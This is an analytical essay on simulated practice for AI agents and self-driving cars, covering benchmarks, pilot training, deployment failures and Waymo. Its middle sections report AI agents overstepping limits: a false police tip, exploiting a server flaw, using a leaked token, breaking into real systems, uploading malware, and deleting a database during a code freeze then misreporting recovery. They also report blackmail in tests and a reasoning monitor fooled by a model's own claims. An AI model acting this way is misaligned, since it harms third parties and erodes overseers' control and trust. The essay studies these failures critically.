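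Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure this difference in programming. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares its test with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where one task describes the hidden checks and states how many times faster the new program must run. FrontierCode gives less complete instructions. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a good programmer would fix both. The test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

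The grader gives a change a score of zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise a weighted score for its quality. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, report that the first version wrongly accepted bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used alternative. The second version has larger tasks and stricter standards, and every model scored lower on it:

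| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, the best so far. The score is an average of quality scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept.

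According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with additional reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on the older test and 6.2 points higher on the harder one, which Cognition released seven weeks after SWE-2. So the benefit of the training carried over, at least between two tests from the company that trained the model. But SWE-2 fell from third on the older test to sixth on the harder one among the eight models Cognition compared. Its score and Kimi K3's both dropped sharply, by nearly the same amount, so the extra practice seems to have added skill without fixing the original model's weakness on larger and less explicit tasks.

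In tests based on office work, too, agents complete many parts of a task without completing the whole. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave models simulated projects with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who wanted different things. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the best overall results but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Epoch AI tested models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart say each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret the results. When Hong tested newer models in November, those that fell short included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

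The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. None of these tests isolates the effect of simulated practice, because the companies don't publish everything they train their models on. But the pattern of results is what one would expect if agents had practised mainly on explicit tasks with automatic graders.

### What airline pilots learn in a simulator

Mishra compares good agent training to flight school, and airline pilots are the best human example of preparation in a simulator. An experienced pilot can qualify on a new type of airliner without flying it, and their first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers.

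However, the pilot already has a lot of experience. In the United States, a pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying time to work for an airline, though some, such as former military pilots, need fewer. After the simulator training, a new jet pilot flies about 25 hours supervised by a more experienced pilot. Other countries offer a co-pilot licence that requires as little as 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators, but those pilots also make real flights and start work beside an experienced captain. The simulator must also meet strict standards, including a comparison with data from real flights, whereas nobody certifies copies of airline websites this way.

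People can learn the wrong lesson even from a good simulator. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York and killed 265 people, after the first officer's excessive rudder movements broke off the tail fin. US investigators found that the airline's training had contributed. One simulator exercise exaggerated the effect of turbulence from other aircraft and encouraged pilots to respond too aggressively.

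An AI agent has a rough equivalent of each stage. Pretraining gives it broad knowledge, though not 1,500 hours of doing the job. An employer can also have a person approve its first bookings. At ten minutes per booking, 25 hours of supervision would cover 150 bookings. An agent that gets one booking in a thousand wrong would have about a 14% chance of making a mistake in that time, so supervision of this length can reveal bad habits but would probably miss mistakes this rare.

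Airline pilots train for rare problems in simulators, where they can practise an engine failure every six months even though they may never have one in the air. Developers could similarly use simulations to give AI agents practice with cancelled flights, expired sessions and hostile websites. Airlines know which emergencies to simulate because investigators have spent decades studying real accidents, so even simulator training depends partly on other people's mistakes.

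### The tests proposed in April 2025

Cotra and Narayanan discussed which results would be evidence against the speed limit. Narayanan thought the most convincing would be a real-world skill built mostly in a lab.

Practice in simulation has carried over best in programming. DeepSeek turned public bug reports and their solutions into tens of thousands of practice environments, and says it didn't take the coding tasks from conversations with users. Its model then repaired 73.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Agents now do useful programming for a great many people, so a large part of a real skill can come from practice before release. But a practice environment for programming is hardly a simulation, because it runs the same code with the same tools as a real project. The bug reports also came from real users of the software. Narayanan's own examples are harder to copy. Planning a wedding,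 for instance, depends on relatives, who are difficult to simulate. Practice before release has been shown to work for much of programming, but not for work that depends on other people.

A reliable agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would also have convinced Narayanan, though he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. The Remote Labor Index comes close to testing whether it can. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, but Fable 5 still matched the professionals on fewer than one project in six.

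The last test was a general assistant that, in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights "out of the box" well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said this would be a big shift, and that he would want to understand how so many obstacles had disappeared so quickly. The obstacles he had in mind were unreliability, cost, missing context and hidden instructions on websites that can take over an agent.

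By December 2026, agents can do each of these things, and companies sell them to do so. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, though simple errors are no longer the main reason. His definition excludes most whole jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

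The assistant therefore exists as a capability, but nobody has shown that it can be left alone with a credit card.

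## Failures that appear only after release

A travel company that tests an agent on a thousand practice bookings learns how the agent fails on those bookings. Real customers may expose a novel failure mode, one that nobody had seen or tested for before deployment. Both camps expect such failures. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned (roughly, to act against their developers' intentions) and that evaluations will often fail to detect it.

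Some failures appear only in real use because they depend on something no test could include. Others are missed because the testers didn't look for them, and a better test would have found them before they did any harm. The best-known cases have different causes, and better testing could have caught some of them but not all.

### A sepsis alarm that depended on the doctors

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, such a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis, because doctors give antibiotics to patients they suspect of having it. On a ward, the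 alarm is most useful before any doctor suspects sepsis, when no one has yet prescribed antibiotics for it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, against records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, it identified only 183.

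A better test would almost certainly have caught this. Wong and colleagues worked from old records, so Epic could have done the same before selling the tool. It needed to test the tool at a hospital whose data it hadn't used and score only the predictions made before the first antibiotic order. A booking agent could go wrong in the same way if its test records included the confirmation email, which names the flight the traveller chose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to get much better at finding such errors, though they point out that these errors are hard to spot in a complex model with many inputs.

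### Conversations longer than the developers expected

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Within days, it was giving hostile or infatuated replies to people who talked to it for a long time, and it told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot respond badly, and soon limited each session to five turns.

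Microsoft also said that it couldn't develop such a product solely in the lab, but the case is weak evidence for that. A second chatbot playing the user could have produced thousands of 50-turn conversations overnight, without any real customers. The testers only had to vary the length of the conversation, as they might vary the language or the topic, without guessing why anyone would talk to a search engine for two hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from Google, which seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

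Real users did find the problem very quickly, though, and the harm was mostly embarrassment. When errors do so little harm, a small early release may be a sensible way to find what the testers overlooked, but it is a poor way to find faults in a hospital alarm, where a failure could harm patients.

### Agents that work around obstacles

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes mistakes that agents made on live websites. The websites belonged to other organisations, including some US government agencies, so the mistakes had real consequences. They weren't strictly deployment errors, because none happened while Claude was working for a customer.

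The most widely reported mistake involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, which was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid submitting a form.

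Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". An agent can't learn from a mistake that nobody has noticed. Nothing in this run looked like an error, because the form had accepted the tip.

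Other cases involved more skill. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool hosted by a university but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses.

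Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence". The company uses the word when Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A booking agent would have many chances to do this. If it ran into United's ban on AI agents, it could look for a way to pass as a human customer instead of telling the traveller.

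The habit probably comes at least partly from training. According to Park's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), Anthropic's explanation is that if a practice environment accidentally rewards an agent for exploiting a loophole, the agent learns that loopholes work and may try them elsewhere. Practice before release can therefore cause a failure that becomes visible only on a live website.

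Testers could have looked for the habit behind these cases by blocking the proper route to a goal, leaving an improper one open, and counting how often the agent took it. They could not have listed every case in advance, since that would have meant thinking of a murder page, a faulty university script, and countless other things. Clearer instructions might also have prevented some of the failures, as Anthropic acknowledges, but Park notes that the company also says vague tasks come up every day in real use.

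Detecting rare behaviour also takes many runs. Anthropic commonly repeats a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, 300 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance. That many attempts would be easy to run on a copied website, whereas each attempt on a live one could send the police another tip.

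### Switching off the live internet

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has become more careful too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did. In nine of 43 runs, Claude took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default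 in its cybersecurity tests.

This is an example from inside an AI company of the speed limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The direct damage was small, but a police department was angry and the White House got involved, which made each further mistake much more serious than a wasted form. The restriction also affects some of the most informative tests. Park explains that tasks such as searching the web for obscure facts are hard to imitate realistically offline, which is why developers ran them on the real internet.

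The suspension doesn't stop customers from using Claude on the web, so Anthropic can still learn from real use, but it has fewer chances to find the failures first.

### Known habits with worse results

In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises that one outside partner had built. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected, and it broke into real systems. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it.

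Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic learned of that attack more than six months after it happened. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

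Anthropic says its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the network was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, and has since added one. A test could have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to combine a technical fault with an impossible task.

The company also denies that this was a new kind of misalignment. It had already reported milder cases of models being reckless in pursuit of a task and interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It was surprised by how much harm those habits could do. Whether real use revealed a new kind of failure depends on how narrowly failures are defined. It was new for a model to upload malware because it thought the internet was fake, but the company had already seen models continue when they should have stopped.

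Developers can find some harmful habits without using real websites. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that, in test scenarios, altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Anthropic wanted to turn abstract worries into specific behaviour that other testers can measure. In earlier tests of this kind, models resorted to blackmail in fictional companies, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing it. This is good evidence that open-ended exploration can find kinds of failure before release, but it doesn't show what share of them can be found this way.

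### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. It still erased his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

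Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the database its agent uses for development from the one customers depend on.

A test could easily have covered this failure. A developer can give the agent a copy of a database, announce a freeze on changes, introduce an error that makes it tempting to start over, and see what the agent does over several hundred attempts. Human programmers have also been accidentally deleting live databases for decades, which is why careful companies keep them separate from development databases.

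The repair took away the agent's access to data it could damage, and didn't require the agent to learn anything. A travel company can do the same by giving its agent a payment card with a low spending limit. But knowing about a kind of failure doesn't prevent it everywhere. In one of the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

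### Failures that nobody could have tested for

Some failures depend on events that happen only after testing ends. Before United banned AI agents, a tester could have simulated an airline with such a ban, but couldn't have known how United would enforce its ban or treat a traveller whose agent ignored it. Agents have to deal with other people's reactions to them, and those reactions develop only once agents are in use.

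Large numbers of automated systems can also cause trouble that none of them would cause alone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading. Similarly, thousands of AI agents that book travel might react to the same cancelled flight by reserving every seat on the next one, then drop most of the reservations a few minutes later. A developer could simulate this with copies of its own agent, but it doesn't have its competitors' agents or know how many there will be.

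Many failures fall between these and the Bing chatbot's, in that a test could include them if somebody thought of them. Driverless cars, for example, have met construction zones with layouts their developers hadn't prepared them for. Although a company can't count the failures it hasn't imagined, it can estimate how often they will occur.

### Estimating how often the next failure will be new

Suppose a company has logged 500 failures of its booking agent and sorted them by kind. Mistyped dates appear dozens of times, while 60 kinds of failure appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then roughly 60/500, or 12%, according to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing.

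To see why, take one failure out of the log at random and pretend it came after the other 499. It would have been new to the company only if it was one of the 60. The chance of that is 12%, and the next real failure should have about the same chance of being new.

The algebra is short. Let *pᵢ* be the share of all failures that are of kind *i*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next one is of kind *i* and that this kind hasn't occurred before is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance of something new:

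Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in *n* failures is Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the next failure is of a new kind after *n* − 1 failures. The estimate is therefore right on average for *n* − 1 failures instead of *n*, which makes almost no difference with 500 failures.

If the agent gets 1% of bookings wrong and each failure has a 12% chance of being a new kind, a new kind will appear about once in every 830 bookings. The agent's next 500 failures should include no more than about 60 new kinds, because the chance falls as more kinds turn up.

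The estimate does not measure how severe the next failure will be. It depends on how the company sorts its log, because putting every wrong date into one category leaves fewer categories with a single failure. It also covers only failures that somebody noticed, so the false police tip would not have been in any log for 72 days.

The most important assumption is that conditions stay the same, so that each new failure is an independent draw from the same mixture as the old ones. A travel company can break this assumption just by growing. Suppose it starts booking school trips, which soon account for a fifth of its failures. If half of those failures are of new kinds, the overall chance that a failure is of a new kind rises from 12% to nearly 20% (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 50%), an increase that can't be predicted from the old log.

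Software updates can introduce new failures overnight. An airline's redesigned payment page can cause several at once, and a new version of the agent can replace its old mistakes with different ones. Adversaries are a worse problem because they search for failures rather than encountering them by chance. A thief who wants an agent to buy gift cards will look for a trick that the company has never seen, then use it on as many customers as possible.

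Before release, the company can apply the same estimate to failures in simulation to see whether more practice there is likely to turn up anything new. But the estimate applies only to the simulation. For example, even a million failures in the first Vending-Bench would not have revealed that the shop agent gave discounts too readily.

### Stopping on unfamiliar ground

A capable agent can avoid a kind of failure it has never met if it recognises that the situation is unfamiliar and then stops or asks for help. If the booking agent recognised nine in ten of the situations that lead to new kinds of failure, and asked for help in each, such failures would fall from one in 830 bookings to about one in 8,300. How often an agent should ask is a separate calculation, because questions also take time.

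To do this, the agent has to notice that something is unusual and let that change its behaviour. In the September incidents, Claude models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

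An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from various points in the original run.

Mythos 5 was the most worrying model. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of that evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model seems to have been able to judge the situation, but having a task to finish distorted its judgement.

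Newer models do better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may exaggerate what they would do on a real network. Even so, avoiding such actions in roughly 70% of attempts is far from the nine in ten that the booking company would want. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini gained access to three real companies' websites by guessing. According to Bot Mutiny, Google says that Gemini stopped each time after getting in.

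Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is reasonable for the break-ins but less reassuring about stopping in general, because many of the October cases came from everyday work such as filling in forms and collecting data.

Training that makes models better at solving problems may make them worse at saying when they can't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no good answer, for instance because a necessary fact was missing. Models with extra training in reasoning were 24% worse on average at declining to answer. Those models are now old, and answering a question is simpler than running an errand, but the pattern resembles an agent's tendency to persist with a task when it is rewarded for finishing.

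A separate system can detect some of these failures. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught behaviour like that in the September incidents. The safeguard in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this.

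The agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A booking agent that can only submit a reservation or keep trying is in a similar position, and an option to hand the booking to a person would be easy to add.

When an employer can name a type of step in advance, such as a payment, the surrounding software can hold every one until a person approves it, even if the page looks ordinary to the agent. The instructions in the Philadelphia case listed steps of this kind, covering logins, personal data and purchases, but not a form for tips about a murder.

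## Self-driving cars as the longest test

Developers have worked on self-driving cars for much longer than on office agents, and both camps cite the result. Narayanan and Kapoor use the two decades of work as evidence for their "speed limit", and the AI Futures Project replies with the example of teenagers. Most of the useful evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because it publishes how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

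### From human drivers to empty driver's seats

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, well before modern deep learning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Its early cars combined many specialised models, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that detected when a light turned green. Waymo therefore spent some of the two decades waiting for methods that a new company could use from its first day.

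Waymo at first relied heavily on recordings of skilled human drivers, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One of its research papers used about 60 days of continuous driving, and another used more than 100,000 miles. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles by mid-2019. Its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, nearly all with an employee ready to take over.

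Supervised driving can reveal a mistake before it hurts anyone. In a safety paper from October 2020, Waymo examined 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with a safety driver and 65,000 without one. Whenever a safety driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done alone. They counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public that October.

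### Whether a new city needs less practice

The service then expanded city by city. Waymo had driven 7.1 million driverless miles as of its December 2023 data release and more than 22 million by June 2024, according to The Verge Today. EVMagz reports 96 million a year later, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles by June 2024 | By June 2025 | By June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' |
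|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15.4 million | 46.4 million | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco area | 5.9 million | 29.9 million | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 855,000 | 16.5 million | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 14,000 | 3.2 million | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's driverless mileage grew faster in later cities. It added more miles in Los Angeles in a single year than it had accumulated in Phoenix by June 2024. But Waymo drove these miles after it launched in each city, so we can't tell from them how much local practice it needed beforehand. The faster growth may also be due as much to money and demand as to better software.

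The crash rates are more informative, because newer cities should have clearly higher rates if Waymo's software had to learn each city mainly from its own mistakes there. Austin has the lowest rate of the five cities, though Waymo has driven less than a quarter as many miles there as in Phoenix. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so although it looks high, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate.

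Most of the skill must therefore have carried over from one city to the next. But Waymo also makes a detailed map of each city before carrying passengers there. It expects its newest simulator to help it enter more markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). New cities probably need less local driving than Phoenix did, but we can't tell from these figures how much less.

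Waymo may also have started badly in Austin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of driving from 2021 to 2024, in which Austin was the only city where Waymo crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo had driven very few driverless miles there by then, so the higher rate could easily be due to chance.

### Imitation with invented mishaps

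In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested how well a self-driving car could learn by imitation. They trained a neural network on 60 days of expert driving from Waymo, cut into roughly 30 million examples. Other software gave the network a map seen from above, with nearby vehicles drawn as boxes, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. The network then planned the car's path for the next two seconds.

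A network trained only to imitate recorded driving could handle stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes, but when a parked car partly blocked the road, it often got stuck behind the car or hit it. The recordings contained no collisions and few recoveries from a bad position, so the network's errors compounded.

A network trained on recordings of driving could also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. If its input includes the car's recent movement, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down, because the car nearly always is in the recordings. When the network drives, nobody has started braking, so the car never stops. Epic's sepsis alarm had much the same fault. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples to force the network to rely on the road scene.

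The researchers then invented mishaps by shifting the car up to half a metre in each direction and turning it up to 60 degrees in the middle of a recorded drive. They drew a smooth path from there back to where the human driver had ended up. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and extra penalties taught the network to avoid both. For a random half of the examples, the researchers switched off the reward for imitation so that only these penalties mattered.

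The final version recovered in all 20 simulated approaches to a bend from a bad position, while the plain imitator recovered in none. In another 20 tests, the final version hit a parked car 10% of the time, while every earlier version hit it about half the time. Yet the plain imitator was better at predicting the path a human expert had taken in ordinary recordings, so a developer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it over the final version.

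The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues still judged it less capable than conventional planning software. They expected that it would need practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, to handle rare and highly interactive situations.

### Adding reinforcement learning

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Imitation taught the software to drive normally, while a simple score penalised it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The researchers sorted ten-second scenes by the estimated risk of a collision or near miss and trained the software on the riskiest tenth. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

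| Training method | Failures in the riskiest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the riskiest scenes, the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better imitator. In ordinary driving, the better imitator slightly outperformed it, though the difference could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning was most useful where there were few good examples to copy. Some of the extra safety may have come from driving more cautiously, because the combined version covered only 88% of the distance.

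A failure in 2.81% of ten-second scenes would mean about one every six minutes, which is far too many for a public road. The simulation made the software look worse than it was, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for this version, another vehicle drove into the self-driving car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

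### A billion miles without a human example

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used no human examples. Copies of one small neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town and learned by practising against each other. AlphaZero learned chess by the same method, called self-play. The copies had to reach their destinations without crashing. The researchers varied how much weight each copy gave to rules such as stopping at red lights, so every copy had to cope with both cautious and reckless behaviour from the others.

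The simulated cars practised for 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles) on randomly distorted versions of eight maps. This took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on the study's price of under $5 per million km. Some skills, such as merging from a blocked lane, became reliable only after about 90 million km, and no company would want a learner to drive that far on real roads.

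The network then beat the best specialised systems on three driving tests without having trained on any of them. In one, built from recordings of real streets, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault. In their own simulator, the network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police. That comparison is too generous to the network because all the other road users were copies of it, set to put safety first. The network also received the positions of other vehicles directly, so it didn't have to detect them itself.

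*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes another team's attempt to use the same general approach for driving in Tartu, Estonia. The team's models did not perform as well as Apple's.

Self-play can also teach habits that work only among copies of the same network. A network rewarded just for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Apple needed nine separately tuned rewards to get natural driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that tuning with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a model to imitate the recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play network for straying too far from what that model would do.

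In nine-second scenes with recorded human traffic, the 30 minutes reduced collisions that were the network's fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. However, the new network left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

This is the closest experiment so far to Cotra's guess that ten million practice games might reduce the real examples an agent needs to 10,000. About 63 years of simulated driving reduced the human examples needed to half an hour. But the practice closely resembled the test. It also used road maps and starting positions from Waymo's recordings, so it drew on more real-world data than the half hour of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested everything in simulation, as Apple did.

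Researchers are also working on the missing step of seeing the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network directly on simulated images, using a version of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning. Companies with vehicles on real roads are more cautious about self-play. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, combines self-play with real-world driving and has a separate safety system check each planned path before the truck follows it.

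### Simulated elephants and real parking lots

Waymo's own simulator has become much more realistic. Its World Model, announced in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos and can generate interactive scenes (Waymo, 2026). Simulators that learn only from a company's own recordings have little to draw on for events its cars have never encountered. With the World Model, engineers can type a request for a tornado or an elephant and get matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). They can also replay a real drive and have the car make a different choice.

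It is harder to establish how closely the simulations match real roads. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Waabi designed the test, and other companies don't publish comparable figures. Even if the score is accurate for ordinary driving, it might not apply to rare events such as tornadoes.

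Even with this simulator, Waymo agrees with Narayanan about the value of real use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because simulations and human supervisors can hide unfamiliar situations. Waymo benefits from this view because it has far more of those miles than its American competitors, but there are good examples to support it. Second Thoughts describes how Waymo's cars once honked at one another in the middle of the night as they crowded into a parking lot where they waited between rides. A simulation with one robotaxi among human drivers would not have included this behavior.

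A large fleet also finds rare problems quickly. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its cars would meet a problem that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. One person driving 13,500 miles a year would meet it about once every 740 years.

To learn from these encounters, Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to search its driving records for anything unsatisfactory, including uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates a better response to the same situation, trains the driving software on it, and tests the change in simulation before releasing it. Few of the lessons can come from injury crashes, because there have been only about 180 in 271 million miles. Most must come from hesitation, awkward turns and near misses, which suggests that a company can learn a lot from mistakes that hurt nobody.

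### A good safety record and a closed freeway

Waymo estimates that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. The 82% depends more on assumptions than the 95% does, because the human figures include an adjustment for minor injuries that people don't report to the police.

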